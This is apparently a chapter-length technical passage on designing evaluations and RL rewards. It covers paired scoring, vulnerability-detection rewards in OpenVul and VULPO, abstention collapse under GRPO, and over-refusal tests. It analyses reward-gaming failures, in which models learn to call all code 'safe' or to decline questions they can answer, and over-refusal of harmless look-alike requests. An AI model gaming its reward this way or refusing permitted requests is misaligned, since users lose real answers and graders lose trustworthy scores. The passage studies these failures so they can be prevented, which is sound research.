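Even when all labels are equally common, a model can still use a feature that predicts the label, such as the topic of a problem. Paired tasks remove many of these shortcuts. Each pair contains two nearly identical tasks with different correct answers, such as a sound proof and the same proof with one faulty step, so the model can't tell them apart by any feature they share.

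The designer can also score by pair, giving credit only if the model gets both tasks right. The table compares the two ways of scoring on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem.

| Policy | Accuracy on single items | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Correct" for algebra, "incorrect" for geometry | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Verifier, right on 65% of each class | 0.65 | 0.42 if its errors are independent |

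A constant answer gets exactly one member of the pair right, so it scores 0. The topic rule, which had a higher Youden's J than the verifier in the running example, also scores 0 because both solutions have the same topic. A random guesser that independently answers "correct" for each solution with probability s scores s(1 − s) on average, which peaks at 0.25. The floor score is therefore 0.25, and running only the constant baselines would wrongly put it at 0.

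The verifier's score on pairs depends on how often it gets both items in the same pair wrong. With 65% accuracy on single items, it gets both items right 0.65² = 42% of the time if its errors are independent, 65% if it always fails on both items together, and 30% if it never does.

Designers used paired examples to counter constant answers well before language models were commonly used as judges. In the original VQA dataset of questions about photographs, always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. For most questions, the second version, released in 2017, added a similar photograph for which the answer was different. Its standard metric still scored each answer separately, so a constant answer still earned some credit.

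BBQ, a 2022 test of social bias, presents each question twice, once with a context that doesn't settle the answer and once with a context that does. "Unknown" is correct only in the first version. A model that always answers "unknown" therefore looks perfectly unbiased on the first version but gets every item in the second wrong. It would score 0 if credit required answering both versions correctly.

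Tests of whether models can find security flaws now score answers in pairs. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) introduce OpenVul, a dataset and training framework built from flawed C and C++ functions and their patched versions. To pass a pair, the model must identify the known flaw in the flawed version and not report it in the patched one. Following the earlier PrimeVul dataset, they also report three kinds of failure: flagging the flaw in both versions, in neither, or only in the patched one.

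These categories contain more information than the pair score alone. Pairs where the model gives the same answer twice cancel out, so the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets backwards equals the rate at which it reports the flaw in vulnerable code minus the rate at which it reports it in patched code. This difference is Youden's J, and its expected value is 0 for any policy that can't tell the two versions apart.

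For example, the researchers' reproduction of a method called ReVD got 4.6% of pairs right and 14.8% backwards, so its J was −0.10. It flagged the known flaw more often after the patch than before it, so the 4.6% isn't a sign of skill.

Pair scoring works best when the model sees the two items separately. If it sees them together and knows that exactly one is faulty, "the first one" becomes a new constant answer, so the designer also has to balance the order. Using the pair score as a training reward makes success rarer, which can slow learning. OpenVul used pairs for evaluation but rewarded each response individually.

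They tested putting both versions in the same training batch, so that every batch had equal numbers of each label. With the full dataset, the share of pairs answered correctly on one attempt rose only from 18.77% to 18.90%, while the share answered correctly at least once in eight attempts fell from 42.43% to 41.32%. For this model, the order of the tasks mattered little once the dataset as a whole was balanced.

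### A balanced dataset that still rewarded "safe"

Half the functions in OpenVul are vulnerable and half are patched, yet one reward still led to a collapse. The researchers began with Qwen3-4B, first trained it on worked analyses from a larger model, and then trained it with GRPO. They compared four rewards:

- *Detection* gives +1 if the model correctly answers whether the code is vulnerable, and −1 otherwise.
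- *Prediction* gives +1 if the model also names the type of flaw, allowing for near matches in a standard catalogue, and −1 otherwise.
- *Reasoning* gives +1 if a learned judge finds that the model's explanation matches the known root cause, and −1 otherwise. On patched code, the model must avoid reporting that cause.
- *Specification* uses a separate checklist for each function to score the verdict, the location of the relevant code and the explanation.

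Under the prediction reward, performance dropped sharply as the model learned to call nearly every function safe. Li and colleagues explain that correctly labeling a function "safe" was much easier than correctly identifying the type of a flaw.

This can happen with equal classes. For example, suppose the model names the right type 20% of the time when it flags vulnerable code, and the grader counts any flag on patched code as wrong.

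| Policy | Average reward, vulnerable code | Average reward, patched code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Always flags a flaw | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| Detects 65% of each class | −0.74 | +0.30 | −0.22 |
| Detects every flaw, no false alarms | −0.60 | +1.00 | +0.20 |

A model that can partly detect flaws gets less reward than one that always answers "safe", and even a perfect detector gets only 0.20 more than the constant answer. If the model assigns probability v to a function being vulnerable, flagging it is right with probability 0.2v and answering "safe" is right with probability 1 − v, so flagging is better only if v is above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

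The 20% is an assumption, but measured rates are similar. In a sample of 400 responses from the untrained Qwen3-4B, 138 correctly flagged vulnerable code, and 16 of those (12%) named a matching type. In a later analysis, the rate for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was 35%. A model would need to be 90% sure before flagging a function at the 12% rate, and 74% sure at the 35% rate.

The imbalance comes from how the reward divides the answers. The dataset covers 179 types of flaw, and the prediction reward effectively treats each type as a separate label. "Safe" is the right answer on half the tasks, while all the types share the other half. The split looks even if you count only "vulnerable" and "safe", so designers should balance the answers that the grader distinguishes, or at least compute the floor score from them.

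The training signal has the same imbalance. If a model ignores its input and flags code with some probability, each vulnerable function pushes it towards flagging a fifth as hard as each patched function pushes it towards "safe". If the model flags half the functions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises this ratio to a third for very large groups, but the net push is still towards "safe".

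The detection reward avoids this problem because "vulnerable" and "safe" are equally easy to guess, but the model trained on it finished below its starting point. The researchers attribute this to rewarding correct labels that came from faulty reasoning. Their sample of 400 supports this explanation. Only about 15 of the 138 correct flags identified the actual root cause, but the detection reward would have reinforced all 138.

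The comparison favours the reasoning reward, however, because the main evaluation also requires the model to give the right root cause. A model trained only to detect flaws might have improved at detection while its explanations got worse.

### Rewarding the reason

The reasoning and specification rewards both made training more stable and improved performance. But requiring an explanation may not stop the model from settling on "safe". In the sample above, the untrained model found the root cause about as rarely as it named the right type. If a wrong explanation is penalized as much as a missed flaw, and any flag on patched code is wrong, requiring the root cause doesn't make "safe" less attractive.

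The incentive may have changed because of how patched code is graded. The patch shows that one flaw is gone, but the function may contain others. Under the reasoning reward, the judge therefore accepts a report of a different flaw in patched code and rejects only a report of the original one.

This makes flagging much less risky. Suppose a model flags every function, correctly naming the known flaw in 20% of vulnerable functions and wrongly naming it in 5% of patched ones. Its average reward is −0.60 on vulnerable code and +0.90 on patched code, or +0.15 overall. Always answering "safe" still averages 0. Looking for flaws therefore earns more reward as long as the model reports the known flaw more often in vulnerable code than in patched code.

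The paper specifies this lenient rule for the reasoning reward and for evaluation, but not for the prediction reward. If the prediction reward used the same rule, the simple model above would include no incentive to answer "safe", so it wouldn't explain the collapse. If the prediction reward used a different rule, the experiment changed both the required explanation and the treatment of false alarms, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

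Because the lenient rule does not penalize a false report of some other flaw in patched code, the model has little reason to avoid such reports. The researchers say their evaluation therefore gives an upper bound on precision. A security team would still have to spend time on every false report.

The reasoning reward also gives full credit for "safe" on patched code without checking the explanation. To address this gap, the specification reward gives 0.4 for a correct verdict, up to 0.2 for locating the relevant code and up to 0.4 for the explanation, and subtracts 0.4 for a wrong verdict. A bare "safe" on patched code earns at most 0.4. To earn 1.0, the response must cite the added safeguard and explain how it prevents the flaw.

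Checking explanations also gives GRPO a training signal when every rollout on a patched function reaches the same verdict, because the explanations can still earn different rewards. But when every rollout wrongly calls a vulnerable function safe, they all earn −0.4 and the group has zero variance, so the check doesn't help the model discover a flaw that none of them mentions.

The disadvantage is extra work, because someone has to design the rubric, a model has to write a checklist for every function, and a judge has to read every response. The researchers made the simpler reasoning reward their default but used the specification reward for the final model in their main comparison.

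### Giving more weight to the harder label

A related method keeps detailed rewards and makes vulnerable functions count for more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, describe an approach by an overlapping team that uses the same starting model and nearly the same training data. For rollout i, the advantage used in the update is

A_i = w_l · w_s · (r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the rollout's reward and r̄ is its group's average. The label weight w_l is greater than 1 on vulnerable functions. The sample weight w_s is larger when fewer rollouts in the group are correct, and close to 1 when about half are.

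VULPO applies the weights to the advantage, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't cancel them. VULPO also drops that division, which the researchers argue ignores differences in difficulty and can give easy tasks too much influence.

The right label weight depends on the grader and on the model's ability. Under the strict grading in the worked example, a weight of 5 would make the two pushes equal, because vulnerable functions otherwise push only a fifth as hard. A larger weight would push the model toward flagging everything. If training raised the model's chance of naming the right type from 20% to 50%, the balancing weight would fall from 5 to 2, so a weight that was right at the start could later be too large. VULPO's grading is more lenient on patched code, so these numbers don't apply to it.

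In VULPO's tests, a small label weight made the model cautious, and it solved relatively few pairs in eight attempts. Increasing the weight improved results for both one attempt and eight, but too large a weight reduced them again. The researchers suspect that a very large weight drew the model toward a narrow set of high-reward patterns that didn't generalise to other kinds of flaw.

They also tested the two weights separately.

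| Weights used | Pairs right on one attempt | Pairs right at least once in eight | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.91% | 44.87% | 36.67 |
| Label weight only | 20.58% | 47.21% | 38.52 |
| Sample weight only | 20.13% | 46.19% | 37.33 |
| Both | 22.60% | 53.91% | 40.09 |

The label weight alone added only 0.67 percentage points on one attempt. The run with neither weight still scored well above the starting model's 14.95%, so the weights weren't necessary to prevent a collapse. But removing the rewards for location and explanation made training unstable and gave the worst results of any reward design tested. The detailed reward seems to have mattered most, and the weights improved the results further.

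The sample weight can also favour the harder label without anyone specifying which label that is. If the model fails more often on vulnerable functions, their groups have fewer correct rollouts and receive larger weights. This may help explain why using both weights together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, though the difference could also be due to chance, since each version was run only once.

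The next table shows the final models' pair outcomes. The researchers reproduced MARCO, an earlier method that rewards only correct detection, on the same starting model. "Neither" includes responses that reported some other flaw, as well as pairs where the model called both items safe.

| Model | Both right | Known flaw reported in neither | Reported in both | Backwards | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
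| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.5% | 87.6% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.04 |
| After training on worked analyses | 15.0% | 79.7% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.12 |
| MARCO | 11.5% | 85.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.10 |
| OpenVul | 21.1% | 68.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 0.16 |
| VULPO | 22.6% | 65.8% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not trained for this task | 22.5% | 72.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.21 |

Both final models still missed the known flaw in about two-thirds of pairs, so the remedies reduced the tendency without eliminating it. VULPO got slightly more pairs right than OpenVul but also got more backwards, so their J values are nearly the same. VULPO and DeepSeek-V3.1 have almost equal pair scores, but DeepSeek-V3.1 separates vulnerable from patched code better.

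### Cues that tell paired items apart

Pairing removes only the cues that both items share. If every patched function has a comment describing the fix, a model can answer perfectly without analysing the code. VULPO therefore removed comments, some of which named the publicly catalogued flaw.

The surrounding code can also reveal the answer. Li and colleagues note that some datasets use the patch to decide which surrounding code to include, even though nobody would know where a flaw is in advance. Other datasets give the vulnerable and patched versions the same context, which leaves out any new function that the fix calls, so a missing definition could mark the patched version.

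Patches often add lines, so length is another possible cue. A designer can test for such cues by training a simple classifier on length, formatting or the number of conditional statements and scoring it by pair. If the classifier scores clearly above 0.25, or its J is clearly above 0, the pairs contain a usable shortcut. A designer can also add a harmless check to the vulnerable version and see whether the model changes its verdict, as it would if it had learned to associate extra checks with "safe".

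A model may also remember a published flaw from its original training. To reduce this risk, VULPO tested 31 pairs whose patches appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models it evaluated. The models ranked in broadly the same order as on the main test, which suggests that memory doesn't explain all of the gain. But each pair is worth about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

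### Different base rates in use

A model trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions will usually be used on a very different mixture. Suppose 100 of 10,000 functions in a codebase are vulnerable. A detector that correctly labels 65% of each class would find 65 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flag 3,465 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

If the detector outputs a probability, the designer can correct it for the new base rate. A probability q learned from balanced data becomes

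qπ / [qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)],

where π is the share of vulnerable functions in use. At π = 1%, a 90% probability falls to 8.3%. The formula assumes that the original probability was well calibrated and that vulnerable and safe functions look the same as they did in training, apart from their frequencies.

A model that outputs only a label can't be corrected this way, but sampling it repeatedly can provide a rough score. Yang and colleagues have their verifier write 16 critiques of each solution and use the share that end in "True" as the score. A user can set a threshold for that score on data with realistic base rates, although the score is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

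Down-sampling can cause a similar mismatch in evaluation. Xiong and colleagues found that their balanced checker had little advantage over an ordinary classifier on held-out steps labelled by the lenient rule. They suspect that balancing had shifted the training data away from the test distribution, where most steps were correct. But their checkers trained without balancing were much worse on ProcessBench, so a designer should still balance the training data and then measure performance on the mixture of cases that users will encounter.

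### Judges that misread explanations

Rewarding reasons works only if the grader can recognise a good one. The OpenVul study checked three possible judges by hand on 400 responses to vulnerable functions. GPT-OSS-120B judged 399 of them correctly, GPT-OSS-20B 395, and GPT-4.1 mini 341.

In all 59 of its errors, GPT-4.1 mini accepted a wrong response. Most of these responses named the correct type of flaw or a similar one but gave a faulty explanation. With this judge, the reasoning reward would partly turn back into a reward for naming the type.

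The judge test also needs a trivial baseline, such as a judge that rejects every response. The untrained Qwen3-4B, which wrote the responses, identified the known flaw in only about 9% of vulnerable functions on the main test. If the sample had the same rate, rejecting every response would have produced about 365 correct judgments, more than GPT-4.1 mini made. GPT-OSS-120B made 399, well above that baseline, but only about 35 of the responses would have tested whether it recognises a correct explanation.

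The researchers trained the OpenVul model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then evaluated it with a different judge, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The model got 20.89% of pairs right under the new judge and 21.08% under the original, and Cohen's kappa between the judges was 0.85. For VULPO, the shares were 22.32% and 22.60%, with a kappa of 0.81. These results make it unlikely that the models gained mainly by exploiting a quirk of one judge. They don't rule out errors that both judges share, and the hand-checked responses came from a model that had never trained against either judge.

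## What happens when "I don't know" is one of the answers?

A model that is allowed to decline can answer "I don't know" to every question. That answer is never a false statement about the world, and most graders give it the same reward whatever the correct answer is. Designers accept this risk because giving no credit for declining encourages guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining.

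Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, partly because benchmarks favor guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that guesses when unsure scores higher on most current benchmarks than the one that declines. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They propose changing how the main benchmarks score abstention. But they point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, so a scheme that rewards declining must also give enough credit for correct answers.

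*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) trained agents to answer questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as who lives where. In one commercial dataset, the agent could not reach the right answer within its step limit on 15.6% of questions, so the researchers added a "no answer" option. When that option earned as much reward as a right answer, the agent learned to choose it every time.

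### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and declining earns a. A model that is right with probability q earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering. Answering is therefore better than declining when

q > (λ + a)/(1 + λ).

When a = 0, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which statisticians call Chow's rule after a 1970 paper. The table shows the results of the formula for several reward schemes.

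| Right answer | Declining | Wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 82% |

The top row shows right-or-wrong grading, and the row below it shows equal reward for "no answer". At λ = 1, answering a question that the model gets right 60% of the time earns 0.2 points on average. At λ = 4.5, answering the same question loses 1.2 points on average, but answering one that the model gets right 90% of the time still earns 0.45.

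When a = 0, a model that always declines scores 0, and many models score lower than that. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites the launch results of AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge that uses λ = 1. Only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

Godin and colleagues settled on a reward of 10 for a right answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong one. On a public dataset, the agent trained with these rewards answered 58% of questions and got 40.1% of those right, compared with 24.8% for an agent that answered everything. The share of all questions it got right fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

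That reward implies a threshold of about 1%, so an ideal agent would have declined far less often. The gap widened when the researchers lowered the reward for a right answer to 0.625, which raised the threshold to about 14%. An agent that answered everything with 24.8% accuracy would still have earned about 0.08 points per question, but the trained agent answered almost nothing. This is probably because its accuracy early in training was below 14%, so it learned to decline before it had learned to find answers.

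A model can also keep answering questions even when the reward favours a constant "I don't know". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model that always declined would earn the maximum. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. On the questions it attempted, its PopQA accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points, to 40.2%, and its GPQA accuracy by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The reward doesn't explain why the model kept answering, so something else in the training must have caused it. A smaller reward for declining is safer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance,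 particularly in larger models.

### How training can miss the threshold

Che and colleagues explain how a model can end up declining questions it can answer, even when the reward favours answering them. Suppose λ = 4.5, and the model has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80% of its training questions and a 95% chance on the other 20%.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.36 |
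| Declines everything | 0 |
| Answers only the questions it knows well | +0.15 |

Answering "I don't know" to every question achieves 94% of the possible improvement over answering them all. To gain the other 6%, the model has to distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

Let s be the model's probability of answering and v the logit of s. Part of v is a tendency common to all questions, and part depends on the question. The collapse happens in four steps.

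1. The reward changes v on each question at the rate s(1 − s) · [q − λ(1 − q)]. The bracket is −3.1 for a weak question and +0.7 for a strong one. If the model starts out answering nearly everything, the average push on the common tendency is downward, and it lowers the probability of answering on strong questions too.
2. As s approaches zero, so does s(1 − s), and even a question worth answering produces almost no gradient.
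3. The KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ at the rate β · s(1 − s) · (v₀ − v), where β is the penalty's weight. This pull contains the same factor, so it fades together with the reward gradient.
4. The average reward rises towards zero as the model answers less. In the analysed case, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the curve looks like steady learning.

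A model that starts at s = 0.88 has v₀ of about 2. At s = 0.001, v is about 9 lower, so with β = 0.01 the bracketed part of the pull is 0.09, against an average push of 2.36. The two would balance only if v fell by 236, and by then the model would in practice never answer. The total penalty is also small. Declining everything adds a KL penalty of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1, which β reduces to 0.02 reward points. An entropy bonus fades in the same way. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as s approaches zero, but standard training from human feedback doesn't use that direction.

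The model can eventually recover, because the part of v that depends on the question keeps growing slowly until the strong questions dominate what little answering remains. Che and colleagues show that the time this takes can grow exponentially with the amount of separation the model still has to learn.

Discarding groups in which every rollout declined doesn't prevent the collapse, because it provably leaves the expected push per rollout unchanged. It also weakens the KL penalty per rollout, because training applies the penalty once per update and each update now takes many more rollouts. With groups of eight and s = 0.001, the penalty per rollout is 125 times weaker.

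### When every penalty becomes 1

Group-relative training adds another distortion once answers become rare. Suppose that in a group of G rollouts, one answers and the others decline. The group then has only two different rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, just as it cancels class weights. The answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whether the designer set λ to 1, 4.5 or 100. Its average advantage is proportional to 2q − 1, as it would be with λ = 1.

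This moves the threshold from 82% to 50%. At λ = 4.5, the model should not answer a question it gets right 60% of the time, but GRPO now encourages it to answer. When answers are common, the penalty still determines whether training encourages answering, so training discourages the model from answering the same question. The two effects can balance at roughly one answer per group, and then the group size rather than the penalty sets how often the model answers such questions.

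Below 50%, both effects push towards declining, so the division doesn't save a model whose accuracy is low on most of its training questions.

### The conditions and the experiments

The proof of collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything must lose reward on average, which means that average accuracy on the training questions is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The questions must share a limited way of turning the model's internal evidence into a decision to answer. If each question had its own adjustable logit, training would come close to Chow's rule.
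- Declining must be an action that the model chooses during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. Their strongest result also assumes that separate parameters produce the answers and the refusals. This isn't true of ordinary language models, so they tested the prediction on real language models.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions in nearly the mixture described above: 80% were questions it answered correctly 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were questions it answered correctly at least 90% of the time. The first token had to be either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion described in the previous section could not have caused a collapse.

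On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it still knew most of the answers but had almost entirely stopped giving them.

A control run showed that the reward signal from the weak questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed that signal and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on the weak questions, the median probability on the strong questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient had a norm of 108.

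The 7-billion-parameter version started and ended training differently. It was already cautious before training, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when offered the option to decline. It still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Its median probability then returned to 1.0, though the average reached only 0.65. This was a single run, and few designers would keep training a model for 6,000 steps after it stopped answering.

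These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a complete language model. They don't show how common it is, because the researchers built the mixture to meet the first condition, and the forced choice at the first token is unlike a refusal in free text.

### The same reward with different outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports success with the rule that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B answered factual questions from the CRAG benchmark using retrieved documents. Training reduced its share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its share of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The trained model declined the remaining 24%. When the reward treated declining like a wrong answer, the model almost never declined after training.

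The main score in TruthRL is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so always declining scores 0. The untrained models scored below 0 in 12 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and access to documents, and the TruthRL models did so in five. After training, Qwen2.5-7B without documents came close to always declining on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. It declined 91% of them and scored −1.7, slightly worse than if it had declined them all.

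Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same reward in *KARL*. They trained models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Abstention rose sharply early in training while accuracy fell. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon declined every question, and learning stopped because every group had zero variance in reward. With larger batches, accuracy still fell, but less.

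They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, the most common kind of group that affected abstention. If six of eight rollouts are wrong and two decline, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 regardless of the size of the penalty, again because the rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation.

The table gives results on Natural Questions. The last column is the average reward at λ = 1, in points per 100 questions.

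| Model and training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Llama, fixed +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
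| Qwen, fixed +1/0/−1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |

The Llama rows show why an early collapse is harmful. The untrained model would have lost reward by answering everything. After training that rewarded only right answers, it got 56.3% right, above the 50% threshold, so answering everything would have gained reward. A model that stops answering in the first few steps never reaches that point.

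Che and colleagues give several reasons why TruthRL's success doesn't contradict their proof. At λ = 1, the designed penalty already equals the effective penalty of 1, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. Curated questions or retrieved documents may also raise accuracy enough that answering every question doesn't lose reward, in which case the first condition fails. If that condition does hold, average reward would rise in a collapsing run too.

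Retrieval may not be the whole explanation. Without documents, the models that Wei and colleagues trained with a right-or-wrong reward got 13% to 47% of questions right across the four benchmarks, so answering everything would have lost reward on all of them. The corresponding TruthRL models still answered an average of 31% of questions with Qwen and 51% with Llama. These figures don't refute the proof, because they come from test questions and its condition concerns training questions. The models may also have been better at telling questions apart than the proof allows, or training may have ended before the models learned to abstain more often. The effect of batch size in KARL suggests that details outside the theory matter too.

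### Rewards that depend on difficulty

KARL's remedy is to reward refusals only when no rollout in a question's group is right. If any rollout is right, the question counts as solvable, and refusals and wrong answers both get −1. Otherwise, refusals get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

This alone doesn't avoid the trap, because declining is still favoured in groups with no right answers. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of only wrong answers and refusals has zero reward variance and doesn't update the model. The second stage applies the solvability rule to every question.

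The half that allows abstention was essential. When the first stage used only right-or-wrong rewards, the model stopped abstaining entirely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and couldn't restore the behavior. When the first stage used only the solvability rule, Llama answered just 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%.

The solvability rule also does little to discourage guessing. If a model is right 10% of the time, 57% of its groups of eight answers contain at least one right answer, and in those groups the rule penalises refusals as heavily as errors. This fits the table, where KARL leaves more wrong answers than the fixed reward does. At λ = 1, KARL's extra right answers outweigh its extra wrong ones for Llama but not for Qwen. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score on which KARL scores higher for both models. That score is 0 for a model that always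 declines and equals accuracy for one that always answers, so it favours models that attempt more questions.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage instead of the reward. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each refusal, where p̂ is the share of right answers among the rollouts that attempted the question. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all did. It is applied after the usual normalisation, because changing the reward would also shift the group average and weaken the signal for rare right answers on hard questions. A version that changed the reward was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the fixed reward.

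TIAR's measured benefit is small. With Llama-3.1-8B, it had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 question sets in AbstentionBench, which is close to what chance would produce. Average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the fixed reward. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the table of representative datasets it is first or tied for first in only two of six with Llama and three of six with Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from one run of 20 steps, and a weaker adjustment performed worse than both no adjustment and the full one, which suggests the results are quite noisy.

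TIAR also doesn't protect against the abstention trap. In the group with six wrong answers and two refusals, it raises a refusal's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73. If every rollout is a refusal, p̂ is undefined and TIAR makes no adjustment.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

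α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule. The designer applies the threshold only when the model is in use, showing the answer if c exceeds λ/(1 + λ) and "I don't know" otherwise. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different values of λ.

The average reward changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(q − c), where q is the true chance of being right, so training pushes c towards q. Because the model always answers, training can still correct its confidence when c is low.

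The reward for being right, α, has to be large enough. Without this reward, a calibrated model that is right with probability q earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 and 1.00 at q = 0. A model could therefore gain by giving answers it knows are wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Any α above 1 removes this incentive. With α = 2, the model earns 1.39 at q = 0.3 and 1.00 at q = 0.

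In a simulation at λ = 4.5 where the model had good evidence about its own accuracy, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions. The policy that could decline during training ended up answering none of them. The confidence policy answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible reward.

The language-model results support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

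Always reporting 69% confidence when 69% of answers are right gives a squared error of 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.21. The same baseline for the larger model gives about 0.05. If the published accuracies and errors cover the same questions, the trained confidence was no better than a constant by this measure. The experiments therefore show that the method avoided the collapse and that accuracy improved, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned which questions to decline.

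There are other limits. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small trained component, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to state it in words. All the runs used one model family, short factual questions and a program as the grader. A learned judge that gave credit for hedged answers would weaken the incentive to report honestly. The design also needs a training signal at every confidence level. When Che and colleagues simulated a version that gave no gradient below the threshold, the learned confidence moved to the threshold and stayed there. Dividing by the standard deviation also slightly distorts the scoring rule, so they recommend subtracting only the group average.

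### Policies that refuse everything

Safety tests have the same weakness when they contain only requests that a model should refuse. A model that refuses everything then scores 100%, and a model that also helps with legitimate requests cannot score higher.

One abstention test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) has this one-sided form, although it concerns missing evidence rather than harmful requests. It uses 100 TruthfulQA questions with the context removed and counts "abstain" as the correct response to every one, so accuracy equals the abstention rate. A separate 50-item test also included answerable questions. On that test, an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items, an error the first test could not detect because it counted every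 abstention as correct.

Safety evaluations also need over-refusal tests, which use harmless questions and count refusals as errors. The hypothetical policies below illustrate why the choice of harmless questions matters. Look-alike requests, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to store together, are harmless but share vocabulary with harmful requests.

| Policy | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Look-alike requests answered |
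|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses anything with an alarming word | 95% | 99% | 10% |
| Judges what the user is asking for | 95% | 99% | 90% |

If a test contains only harmful requests, the policy that refuses everything looks best. Adding ordinary requests shows that it refuses those too, but the policy that reacts to alarming words still looks as good as the one that judges the request. Only the look-alikes, which are harmless requests containing alarming words, separate these two policies. On harmful requests and look-alikes together, Youden's J is 0 for refusing everything, 0.05 for reacting to words and 0.85 for judging the request.

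Designers can also match each harmful request with a look-alike and score by pair, so that refusing everything earns nothing.

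## What changes when the score comes from a model or from agreement?

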